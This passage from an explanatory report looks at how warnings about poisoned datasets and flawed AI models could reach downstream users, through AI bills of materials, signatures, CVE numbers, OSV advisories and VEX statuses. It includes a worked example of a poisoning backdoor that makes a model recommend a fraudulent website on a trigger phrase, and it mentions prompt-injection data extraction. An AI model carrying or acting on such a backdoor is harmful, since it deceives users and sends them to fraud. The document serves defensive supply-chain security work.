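For a less popular base model, a much larger share of the warnings would be wrong. If the model had 29 descendants, the average family size on Hugging Face, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 25 correct warnings and 200 wrong ones.

This is why the precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would not hold on a hub. Most of the models they tested descended from a candidate parent, whereas in this example only one in a thousand does. When they tested for a single suspected parent and half the pairs were truly related, precision was close to 100%. Their formula puts it at about 99.8% for the larger collection, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 0.15%. At that rate, the test would still flag about 3,000 unrelated models on the hub. The lab would also have to send 6 billion prompts, or 1 billion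 with the team's more efficient prompts.

Weight comparison probably makes far fewer mistakes, given the large gap between related and unrelated models, but the published tests are too small to show how few. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false positives in 107 difficult comparisons. A method with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons, and it would wrongly flag some 56,000 unrelated models. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 comparisons without a mistake.

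The lab could start with declared descendants, screen the remaining models by their weights, and look for a document or a second kind of test to confirm each match. Repeating the same query test would help less, because two models that resemble each other for reasons other than shared ancestry will match again.

The right threshold also depends on what the message claims. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for disputes over copied models, where they consider a false accusation the worst error, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. A mistaken note saying that a model may be affected, and explaining how to check, would harm its owner less than a false accusation. The lab could reasonably send such notes on weaker evidence, but not to 20,000 strangers.

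### What stays hidden

Undisclosed training data is the largest gap. If the lab never says that B was trained on D, ModSleuth has no disclosure to read, and none of these comparisons can connect a dataset to a model. The same problem arises when a company privately uses B to filter or grade its data. If a flaw has a known trigger, someone could test the trigger on every public model without knowing the models' ancestry, but a wrong label or an illegal image has no trigger to test.

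Commercial products are hard to trace when the company keeps the model's weights secret. Outsiders can then only query the model, and they have to suspect the right parent model before they can test for it. Cisco gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor that was partly built on the open model Kimi 2.5.

Outsiders cannot trace the ancestry of the hospital's private deployment, P, because they cannot read its weights or send it prompts. Only the hospital can connect P to Q, and only if someone there recorded which model they installed.

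## Can an AI bill of materials show who is affected?

The hospital in the example family can connect its private deployment P to the public model Q by recording which model it installed. That record would be the start of a bill of materials, a list that software companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw is in anything they run. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) also covers models and datasets. With a complete one, the hospital could find out that P descends from dataset D even though nobody at the lab knows the hospital exists.

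### How a software bill of materials works

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, their components, and so on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 other organisations, lists eight facts to record about each component, including its name, version, producer and licence. The most useful of the eight for finding flaws is an identifier that a program can look up.

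One common identifier is the package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/scanreader@2.3.1` for version 2.3.1 of scanreader, an invented package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python code. Suppose scanreader's maintainers announce that versions 2.0 to 2.3.1 let attackers read patients' files. The hospital's security software searches its SBOMs for the name, finds it in the appointment system and compares the version. Without SBOMs, the hospital would have to ask every supplier. Even after a match, the appointment system may not use the flawed part of scanreader, and its supplier can publish a separate statement (a VEX document) saying whether it does.

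A search that finds nothing is also useful, because the hospital can stop worrying about scanreader, provided the lists are complete. CISA wants recipients to be able to rely on such a result, so the 2026 guidance asks for components at every level, while the 2021 version asked only for the top level. If a fact is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

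### What models and datasets need

An SBOM for model F could follow CISA's rules and still omit B and D. CISA defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another, and F runs without B's files or any training data. The definition works better for an adapter, which needs its base model to run. CISA also says an SBOM should list code that a developer copied from another project, which is closer to what happened when the company fine-tuned B. But the guidance leaves AI-specific fields to other documents.

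An AI-BOM therefore has to record how a model was made as well as what it needs to run. It should list the exact versions of the parent models, the training data and any models that generated or filtered that data.

The two most widely used SBOM formats can both do this. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, treats a model as a component with its history nested inside it. SPDX instead stores separate statements about pairs of things, using the verbs listed in its *RelationshipType*.

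| What to record | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An AI package |
| Its parent | An entry under `pedigree`, `ancestors` | F `descendantOf` B |
| Its training data | An entry under `datasets`, either a description or a reference to a separate component | B `trainedOn` D |
| A model that wrote the data | The dataset's own component | B `generates` S |
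| Its known descendants | An entry under `pedigree`, `descendants` | B `ancestorOf` F |

SPDX is particularly convenient for recording links through training data. The relationships "B `generates` S" and "M `trainedOn` S" together connect the university's model M to B. The fields on a Hugging Face model card cannot express this connection.

Both formats are weaker at recording changes to the parent. SPDX 3.0.1 has no separate relationship for fine-tuning, quantizing or merging. The CycloneDX guide recommends recording all such changes, but its example mentions fine-tuning only in a text description. The type of change matters because the backdoor experiments showed that fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor, while quantization usually doesn't. SPDX may improve in its next version. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the draft has 76 relationship types, up from 59. However,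 the draft is only for testing, and SPDX (2026) warns that some features may change before the final release.

A valid record may also omit all of this. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require two statements about each model's licence but don't mention parents or training data. The *Dataset* profile requires the same two statements. The company could also describe its training data only in the free-text field *informationAboutTraining*, where a person could read about it but a program looking for `trainedOn` would find nothing.

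### Finding D from a record of F

Here is the main part of an invented CycloneDX record for F, slightly shortened. The characters after each @ identify a commit.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "company/F",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/company/F@7d21c0e",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "lab/B",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/lab/B@4e9a13b" }
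    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [
        { "type": "dataset",
          "name": "Company support chats",
          "classification": "private" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the lab announces that D contained poisoned examples at commit b80f52d. A program working for the company would search as follows:

1. It looks for D among F's datasets and finds only the company's support chats.
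2. It reads F's ancestors and finds B at commit 4e9a13b.
3. It fetches the lab's own record for that version of B.
4. It finds D at commit b80f52d among B's datasets, and reports that F is possibly affected.

The hospital's search would start at Q and reach F's record one step later. If either program had checked only the datasets in the first record it opened, it would have wrongly reported the model as unaffected.

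The search also fails if the lab never published a record for B. Starting from Q, the hospital needs three records (Q's, F's and B's), each written by different people. If each of them had an even chance of publishing a complete record, the hospital would succeed one time in eight. The company can improve those odds by copying B's record into its own, since CycloneDX allows an ancestor to be listed as a full component, including its datasets. The copy would become out of date if the lab later corrected the original.

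Versions of models and datasets are harder to match than versions of ordinary software. The scanreader warning could cover "2.0 to 2.3.1" because version numbers have an order. Commit identifiers don't show which commit came first, so the lab would have to list every affected commit of D, or the program would have to consult the repository's history. Some records won't contain a commit. The CycloneDX guide's example of a model derived from Llama 3.2 gives the parent's identifier but no commit. Another example in the guide gives two different datasets the same name, presumably through a copying mistake, and only their identifiers distinguish them.

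The guide covers quantized models more carefully. One repository may hold the same model at several levels of compression, and CycloneDX can identify each file separately, so the hospital could record which version of Q it installed. If a backdoor appears only under some quantization methods, that record could show whether P is affected.

### The G7 agencies' list

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, an agreed list of what an AI-BOM should contain. The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the list as concrete guidance on what people can reasonably expect. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group divided the list's 50 elements into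 seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author and date of the bill |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, flow of data between them |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, version, hash, description |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Identifier, provenance, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, link to known vulnerabilities |
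| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness scores, uptime |

A model's parent shares the "Model description" element with the model's abilities, limitations and intended uses. The element's examples include models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, so they cover more than Hugging Face's base model field. But the company could fill it in with "F answers patients' questions and is based on B". A person would understand this, but a program would have to extract the name "B", which might match several models. Many Hugging Face uploaders leave out the parent's owner even in a field intended for programs.

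Derivation appears in two other places. The element for software dependencies covers components "largely derived" from others, which is broader than CISA's definition. Datasets have a similar element, but its description begins with software used to create the dataset, and all its examples are tools for managing, labelling and filtering data. Somebody who followed the examples might list the tools and forget the parent dataset, though they would probably still list B if B did the filtering. Datasets also have no version element, so a reader could tell the poisoned D from a corrected one only if the identifier or hash changed.

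The agencies state that the elements are not mandatory. They also accept that a list won't do much for security by itself. Organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and to advisories, which are published records of flaws.

### A shorter list with lineage in its own field

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) give the best-developed criticism of the G7 list in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs. They object that a list nobody has to follow can't serve as a minimum, that some of its elements are too vague for different organisations to fill in the same way, and that the agencies wrote it without enough input from the people who would use it.

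The first objection, that the guidance creates no requirements, is the weakest. CISA's minimum elements for ordinary software don't create requirements either, and a voluntary list can still become a standard if buyers insist on it. Vagueness is a more serious problem. The memo's examples are "security controls" and "model input-output properties", but model lineage is also vague when it is recorded inside a general description. Two companies could both follow the guidance and still produce records that no single program could search.

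Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with 21 fields, 12 about datasets and nine about models, on top of a full software bill of materials. They divide the dataset fields by how easy the information is to collect.

- **Available now:** a dataset's name, version, location, integrity reference (such as a hash), sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator.
- **Needing more work:** the sources of the data, the datasets it came from, its country of origin and what people did to it.

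The bill of materials has a separate field for model lineage, defined as the model or models from which the listed model came. Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly identified risks, but hard to record precisely after merging or extensive retraining.

For the example family, this would clearly improve on a general description. F's record would have a field listing B, and G's would have one listing both F and M. The university's link to B would be less certain because it depends on what S's record contains about its sources and processing. Friedman and Leiserson think those fields need further work before organisations can standardise and automate them.

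Many of the largest model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so those fields in an AI bill of materials will often be empty for the models people use most. Friedman and Leiserson propose keeping the fields and having suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown".

This small change would make alerts more useful. Suppose the lab had refused to disclose B's training data. If F's record omitted the training data, the hospital's program would find no mention of D and might clear P. If the record listed the data as withheld by the lab, the program would return "unknown" and the hospital would know whom to ask. CISA's distinction also helps, because asking is worthwhile only if the lab is withholding the answer, not if it has lost track of its own data.

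Marking training data as "unknown" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether a product is affected. If most commercial products contain a model with secret training data, every alert about a dataset will produce a long list of products that might be affected, which wouldn't help anyone set priorities.

A supplier might be willing to answer a narrow question without publishing its full bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson point to a provision in the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 that calls for government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware from three named Chinese companies. A contractor can do that without handing over a full parts list. The lab could likewise confirm whether it had used D and keep the rest of its recipe secret. The memo's sample contract language would oblige suppliers to keep an inventory good enough to assess new risks promptly. The customer would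 still have to trust the supplier's answer, and Friedman and Leiserson would prefer that buyers eventually receive the bill itself.

### How many bills exist, and how complete are they?

Most of the evidence on adoption is counts of tools and rules. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations on SBOMs in June 2026, and more than 24 tools that signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024. For AI-BOMs, they mention several companies that sell them, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally. These figures don't measure how many products have a bill or how good the bills are, and Friedman and Leiserson describe practical implementation as nascent.

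CISA is more optimistic about ordinary SBOMs. The 2021 guidance included a request that recipients tolerate mistakes. CISA dropped this from the 2026 version, saying that better technology has made the data much more reliable and that recipients can now expect it to be accurate. CISA offers no measurements to support this, and treats checking a bill for accuracy and completeness as outside the document's scope.

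Existing data on Hugging Face allows a rough estimate of how complete AI-BOMs can be. The easiest source for a program that generates a bill for somebody else's model is the model card, and a bill generated from the card can't be more complete than the card. When Chen and colleagues checked cards by hand, they found that the cards left out nearly a third of parent models and most training datasets.

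A search that finds nothing is less reliable than that suggests. Of the 201 models in that sample with no declared parent, 79 actually had one. If a program had turned those model cards into AI-BOMs without marking the gaps, about 39% of the bills that listed no parent would have been wrong. Users could not then assume, as they conveniently can with SBOMs, that an unlisted component doesn't affect them.

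A better generator would use more sources than the card. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that combines information from source code, user guides, Hugging Face and GitHub, and flags conflicts between them, for example over licensing. Such a tool should help considerably, because most of the links Adhikesaven and colleagues found weren't on any Hugging Face card, but it can't recover anything the developers never wrote down.

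The developer is in a much better position, because its software has to open B's files and the training data during fine-tuning. A program could record both at that moment, with their exact versions. Someone who writes the bill a year later has to rely on memory and old documents. CISA and the G7 agencies ask authors to record the stage of development at which they generated the bill. In an AI-BOM, this would help readers judge how far to trust an empty field.

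### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash in a bill of materials lets the bill's owner check that a file is the one listed, and it identifies exact copies that have different names. It doesn't link a model to the one it was derived from, because changing even one weight produces a completely different hash.

Very large or constantly changing datasets are also difficult to hash, as Friedman and Leiserson point out. In a dataset of links such as LAION-5B, the hash of the table of links stays the same when somebody replaces an image behind one of them. LAION needed separate fingerprints of the images to detect such replacements.

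A hash is only useful if it comes from someone trustworthy, and a digital signature lets users check who it came from. To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and check the signature with the publisher's public key, and the check fails if even one byte has changed.

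This would have helped with the abandoned account names that Saraf and Balassiano investigated. A stranger who registered the company's old name could upload a malicious model as F, but couldn't sign it with the company's key. A program that required the company's signature would reject the replacement.

However, a valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If the lab signed B before discovering the poison in D, the signature remains valid because the files haven't changed. An attacker can also sign their own malicious model. A signature on a bill of materials proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the bill is complete.

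How F's signature should relate to B's is less obvious. The lab's signature covers B's files, and full fine-tuning produces different files, so the hospital can't use that signature to check F. It also wouldn't make sense for the lab to sign F, since it had no part in the fine-tuning and can't vouch for the result.

The company could instead check the lab's signature before it starts, include B's hash in the bill for F, and then sign F and the bill together. If the volunteer does the same for Q, the hospital can trace Q back to B, because Q's signed record contains F's hash and F's contains B's. Nobody could later swap one parent for another without invalidating a signature. The hospital would also know which version of B to look up in an advisory.

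The chain would still depend on the company's honesty, because a signature can't prove that the company started from B. A company that wanted to hide a parent could sign a false record. Someone with access to both sets of weights could test the claim using the comparison methods described earlier, but there is no such check for the training data.

If the lab retracts B, F's signature should stay valid, because its claim about F's files is still true. A program following the chain could report that one of F's ancestors has been withdrawn and leave the decision to the hospital. Rejecting every descendant automatically would be too drastic, since many may not have inherited the flaw.

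### The lab still doesn't know whom to warn

A bill of materials helps people who have a product look up the models and datasets it was derived from. The lab instead needs a list of everyone who has something derived from D. It can't get this list from its own records, because nothing had been derived from B when the lab released it.

CycloneDX and the G7 list both have a place for known descendants, but somebody has to keep it up to date. Users add thousands of models to Hugging Face every week. The lab hoped to use the bill to find descendants of B, but it would have to find each new one before adding it to the bill.

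If every bill were public, a search engine could collect them and reverse the links, so that anyone could look up which bills list B as an ancestor. For public models, this would resemble Hugging Face's family trees, with exact versions and better coverage of training data. The search would find F, Q and G. It would also find M if the university had recorded which model generated S.

It probably wouldn't find P. CISA expects suppliers to make SBOMs promptly available to people who need them, but lets suppliers withhold them from others. The hospital would have good reason to keep its own list private, because an attacker who saw it would know which flaws to try. Under the scheme where suppliers only keep an inventory and answer questions, even customers wouldn't see the bill.

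Contracts partly solve this problem. A company that sells F to a clinic knows who the clinic is and can pass on a warning from the lab. It can use the bill to identify which of its products may be affected, and its sales records to find whom to contact. In the example family, this works for the company's customers but not for the hospital, which downloaded Q from a volunteer who doesn't know who has the file.

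The hospital could still check for itself. If it keeps a bill for P, and the records for Q, F and B are available, its software can compare the whole chain with new advisories every night. Neither the lab nor the volunteer has to know about the hospital, and the hospital doesn't have to reveal what it runs. This is the strongest argument for AI-BOMs as part of a warning system, because nothing else discussed so far can reach a private deployment. This check works only if the lab publishes the flaw in D where the hospital's software looks, with an identifier that matches the one in B's record.

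## How can a flaw be published and the warning delivered?

The hospital's nightly check can find only the flaws on the list it compares its records with. Software developers have such lists, along with tools that alert them when something they use is listed. A lab with a poisoned dataset can use parts of this system, but other parts don't cover models or data.

### From a software flaw to an alert

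Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in scanreader, the invented package in the hospital's appointment system, and tells the maintainers, who prepare a fix. The flaw then gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue of publicly disclosed security flaws, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one.

Organisations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another authority number it. A supplier therefore can't keep a public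 flaw off the list by ignoring it. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and an authority can't withhold a number because there is no fix.

The next step is to list the flaw in a database that programs can search. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* describes a format that lists the affected versions or commits precisely enough for a program to check them. Google maintains OSV, and GitHub, where many developers keep their code, publishes its own database in the same format. One flaw can have several identifiers, but OSV links them, according to *OSV*, a documentation page for Dependency-Track, a tool that uses this data. OSV has also started to import CVE records directly, without waiting for the US National Vulnerability Database to process them, as Lowe reports in *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* (2026).

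Matching relies on the package URL, which became an Ecma International standard, *ECMA 427* (2025). Package-URL's *purl spec documentation* lists seven parts: scheme, type, namespace, name, version, qualifiers and subpath. The address `pkg:pypi/scanreader@2.3.1` uses only the scheme, type, name and version. If the developers of the hospital's appointment system have turned on alerts, GitHub notifies them when an advisory reviewed by its staff names a package they depend on. It sends no alerts for unreviewed vulnerability entries.

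Finally, the developers use a VEX document to tell their customers whether the flaw affects a product. The document gives the product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A status of "not affected" needs a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the flawed code, and "affected" needs advice on what to do.

This doesn't always work smoothly even for software. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) reports that participants complained that gaps in identifiers and in the mapping of flaws to products limit automation and confuse people downstream. But scanreader does keep its name when somebody builds it into an appointment system.

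### Can a flaw in a model get a CVE number?

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that let someone violate a security policy. Numbering authorities must not accept or reject a flaw solely because it involves a particular type of technology, such as AI. The rules for judging flaws have no special provisions for weights or training data, so an authority has to apply the general ones. The table is an attempt to do that, but the CVE Program might decide some cases differently.

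| Flaw | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs hidden code when it opens a model file | Yes | Ordinary weakness in a product |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Possibly | Authorities may count products that someone has modified to be malicious |
| Malware added to a model file | Possibly | Same rule, though general-purpose malicious code doesn't count |
| Jailbreak | Unclear | Getting round an inherently imperfect defence usually doesn't count |
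| Personal data in a training set | Unclear | Harms confidentiality, but not through an obvious exploit |
| Illegal images in a training set | Probably not | No obvious security impact |
| Wrong labels or leaked test questions | Almost certainly not | No security impact |

Most of the dataset withdrawals described earlier fall in the lower half of this table. Neither LAION, for LAION-5B, nor the researcher who corrected German Credit could have relied on a CVE number to spread the news. When an authority can't decide clearly after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning a number. That helps with the unclear cases but not with those in the last row.

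The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on AI. In January 2025 its AI working group got "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey, which the CVE Program (2025) took as a sign that AI vulnerabilities were still hard to define. By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. It emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

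CVE-2024-3303, listed in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, fits that description. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing code. The record gives three ranges of affected GitLab versions, each ending just before a fixed release, so an administrator knows exactly what to install without the record having to identify a flawed model.

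In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA goes further and argues that jailbreaks, extraction of training data and similar attacks work to some extent on any model, so a CVE number for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA says the application should restrict who can query the model and filter its output. It compares this with a website that passes visitors' text straight to its database, which lets an attacker extract private records. The fault lies with the website, since the database works as designed.

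NVIDIA would usually not assign a number to a flaw in a model. It would first ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether a number would help users find and fix that particular model. It sees one possible exception, a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but even then it often prefers to check where the data and files came from.

This argument is persuasive about jailbreaks in general, but the exception is one of the cases where downstream owners most need a warning. If poison in D gave B a backdoor, B misbehaves in a way other models don't, and its users can stop using it. Checking B's origin wouldn't help them, because B really did come from the lab. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping their flaws off the list. Palo Alto Networks, which has an interest too because it sells security products, wants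 new standards for AI vulnerabilities built into programmes such as CVE, according to its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic recently became temporary numbering authorities. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for flaws that the companies' models discover in software, so it has little bearing on flawed models.

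### Databases without model hubs

A CVE number for B wouldn't by itself produce an alert. GitHub reviews advisories for packages from 12 sources, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and none of them is a model hub. An April 2026 copy of OSV's list of sources on docs.rs has 48 entries, including many versions of Linux and extensions for a code editor, but not Hugging Face. The *OSV Schema* from OpenSSF, the foundation that maintains the format, doesn't include a model hub either.

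These lists can grow, as they did in August 2026 when GitHub extended its malware alerts from npm to eight sources of packages. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub imported an existing public collection of reports because extending its own detection would have taken years. Somebody who maintained a similar collection for models could reasonably ask GitHub to import that too. The malware format would suit the five files that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, because a malware advisory has no fixed version to recommend and tells users to remove the package.

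Insights DB, from the security company Protect AI, is probably the nearest thing to an advisory database for models. Nguyen and colleagues took their flagged models from it. The database covers code that runs when a program loads a model, unsafe operations while the model runs, and backdoors built into a model's structure. A backdoor that B learned from D would not fit these categories, because it would leave B's structure unchanged.

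Identifiers are less of an obstacle, because package URLs already cover Hugging Face models, with a commit in place of a version number. A user pointed out on GitHub that these URLs couldn't distinguish copies of one model in different file formats. That matters when only one of the files contains malware, but much less when the backdoor is in weights that all the copies share.

Closed commercial models are harder to match to an advisory. Ngo, of Microsoft, notes that an AI bill of materials for one may contain only the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. If a clinic buys such a product, an advisory that names D or B will match nothing in the clinic's records. The vendor would have to publish another advisory naming the product.

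### Which versions are affected?

The scanreader warning covers a range of versions. The lab's warning can likewise cover a range of B's commits, but no such range will include F, because F isn't a later version of B and has its own name, owner and history.

The lab would do better to name the flawed commits of D and B than to list every known descendant. For a family like that of Qwen1.5-0.5B, the list would need more than 32,000 entries, and people would add new models before the lab finished it. The lab could instead state a rule that anything with one of the flawed commits in its ancestry is possibly affected. A program can apply this rule by following bills of materials upstream, as the hospital's did. The rule also covers private models and models that nobody has made yet, but it fails wherever the ancestry is missing.

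CVE records already let an authority mark a product "unknown", meaning that it may be affected. The authority should replace this label with a definite answer within a reasonable time, but the label can stay permanently if nobody has investigated, so it suits a model whose owner has disappeared.

Somebody still has to publish the definite answers. The company could issue its own advisory for F and cite the lab's. It might also add F's status to the lab's record. From April to July 2026, the CVE Program tested a similar arrangement, letting suppliers add information to records that other numbering authorities had written. The program limited the test to suppliers that were already numbering authorities themselves (*CVE Announce*, 2026), which would exclude a volunteer who quantizes models.

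It is also unclear whether the whole family should share one CVE number. Products that share vulnerable code must share a number. If they don't share that code, or the authority can't tell whether they do, each should get its own. This rule is easy to apply to a copied library, but full fine-tuning changes every weight in B, and nobody can point to the "code" that F still shares with it. Taken literally, the rule could produce thousands of numbers for one poisoned dataset. A single number for the poison in D would be much easier to search for, and the CVE Board can grant exceptions to its rules.

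### An advisory for dataset D

Suppose 250 documents in D cause a model trained on D to recommend a fraudulent website whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The lab could describe this in OSV's format roughly as shown below, although OSV does not yet accept "Hugging Face" as an ecosystem. The fields at the end are invented, and the example omits the repository's address.

```json
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-2026-0001",
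  "published": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "summary": "Poisoned documents in dataset D plant a backdoor",
  "details": "250 documents teach models to recommend a
              fraudulent website after a trigger phrase.",
  "affected": [
    { "package": { "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
                   "name": "datasets/lab/D" },
      "ranges": [ { "type": "GIT",
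                    "events": [ { "introduced": "b80f52d" },
                                { "fixed": "e52c7d1" } ] } ] },
    { "package": { "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
                   "name": "lab/B" },
      "versions": [ "4e9a13b" ] }
  ],
  "database_specific": {
    "flawed_part": "forum-posts",
    "descendants": "possibly affected until tested",
    "test": "Ask the lab to run the trigger test",
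    "advice": "Do not train on the flawed commits of D.
               No repaired version of B is available yet."
  }
}
```

A program would use D's history to work out which commits lie between b80f52d and e52c7d1. The `flawed_part` field could save some people a lot of work. For example, anyone who can show that they trained only on D's encyclopedia articles doesn't need to investigate further.

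The lab can speak for B and for the synthetic dataset S, which it made itself. The other owners have to decide on their own statuses. On the day of publication, a careful set of VEX statements would look like this:

| Artifact | Who decides | First status | Evidence needed for a final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Lab | Affected | Already available: training records list D at b80f52d, and the trigger works |
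| S | Lab | Under investigation | A search of S for the phrase, the website and paraphrases of either |
| F | Company | Under investigation | The commit of B it started from, then trigger tests on F |
| Q | Volunteer | Under investigation | Trigger tests on each quantized file |
| P | Hospital | Under investigation | A hash that matches Q, then tests under the hospital's own instructions |
| M | University | Under investigation | The result for S, then trigger tests on M |
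| G | Hobbyist | Under investigation | Trigger tests on G, whatever the results for F and M |

"Affected" is easier to support than "not affected", because one clear response to the trigger can be enough. The best evidence for "not affected" is a record showing that the flaw was never there. If the company had started from an older version of B, trained before the poison entered D, it could clear F without any tests.

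Otherwise the owner has to rely on tests that find nothing. If a backdoor works on a share r of prompts containing the trigger, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the backdoor works at a rate r of 8%, 36 tests bring the chance of missing it below 5%, but if r is 1%, it takes 299 tests. The company's statement should therefore include the number of tests and the instructions F was running under. After 299 clean tests, "not affected" would mean "if the backdoor is still there, it probably works less than 1% of the time", which may not reassure someone whose agent could meet the trigger hundreds of times a day.

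Some of the usual reasons for declaring software unaffected by a flaw don't apply well to AI models. A supplier can say that its product contains a flawed function but never calls it, but nobody can say that a group of weights in F is never used. A supplier can also argue that attackers can't reach the flaw. The hospital might argue this if only its staff can type into P, but the argument fails as soon as they paste in a patient's email.

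If the volunteer never replies, Q stays under investigation indefinitely, and the hospital has to run its own tests on P. It doesn't have to publish anything, because a VEX statement about a private system is useful mainly to the people who run it.

### What Hugging Face does now

Hugging Face scans files for malware each time an owner changes a repository. If a file looks unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". This is reasonable for future visitors, but someone who downloaded the file before its removal and later returns to the page may find no sign that anything was wrong.

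The hub also shows results from outside scanners. Many of them concern pickle, a common format for saving model weights that can run code when a program opens the file. The hub lists the outside code that each pickle file calls on, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. That is nearly 4% of repositories, whereas Düzgün's scan of the whole hub found five malicious models. The counts differ partly because Protect AI's includes models that were only suspicious. Code inside a weights file isn't always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog's tool, and the tool tries to work out what the code does before raising an alarm. If scanners flag thousands of harmless models, users could learn to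 ignore the warnings.

None of this would detect the poison in D. The scanners look for dangerous code in files, and B's file contains only ordinary numbers.

The hub can also send messages. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, it notifies users by default, by email and on the site, when someone mentions them in a discussion, comments in a discussion they have joined, or starts a discussion in a repository belonging to someone they watch. A flaw in an ancestor doesn't trigger a notification by default. The lab could get round this by opening a discussion on F's page and mentioning the company by name. Doing that by hand for a few dozen descendants would be tedious, and for thousands it would look like spam.

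After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens (the passwords that programs use to log in) and review recent activity on their accounts. The company was still assessing whether the incident had affected customer data and said it would contact affected parties directly. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and had checked its own published software and found it clean.

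This advice was useful because every account holder could act on it before the investigation finished. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reported that Hugging Face had also notified people individually after an earlier incident in 2024. But both incidents concerned accounts, and the company knows who its account holders are. If someone had altered Q, the people at risk would have been those who had downloaded it. "No evidence of tampering" is also a weaker claim than "checked and found clean", and the company didn't explain how it had examined the models. One reader asked below the announcement whether there was a notification feed for future incidents.

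### Reaching the people who use a model

Hugging Face could do more with the records it has. When the lab reports the flaw in D, the hub could put a notice on D's page, follow the declared links to B's descendants, and message their owners. In the example family, the messages would reach the company, the volunteer and the hobbyist if they had all declared their models' parents, which many uploaders don't do. The messages would miss M unless the lab also reported S and the university had listed S on M's card.

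A notice on a web page doesn't reach a program that fetches a model automatically. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of flagged models and found them in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. A hub or a volunteer could run the same search and notify the projects it finds, or GitHub could build the search into its alerts. These warnings would reach developers who have no Hugging Face account, but not those whose code is private.

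A company that sells access to F through an API (an interface through which customers' programs send prompts to the company's servers) is in a much better position. It has an account and probably an email address for each customer. It also holds the only copy of F that they use, so it can replace F for all of them at once.

If the company replaces F quietly, little is lost as long as customers have nothing to do. But some customers may have used F's answers as training data, and replacing F doesn't remove the flaw from what they built. Under the CVE rules, an authority should disclose a flaw and assign it a number if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. CVE records can also identify an affected product by date, which suits a hosted model with no public version numbers. The company can then tell customers to check any data they collected from F between, say, March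 and June.

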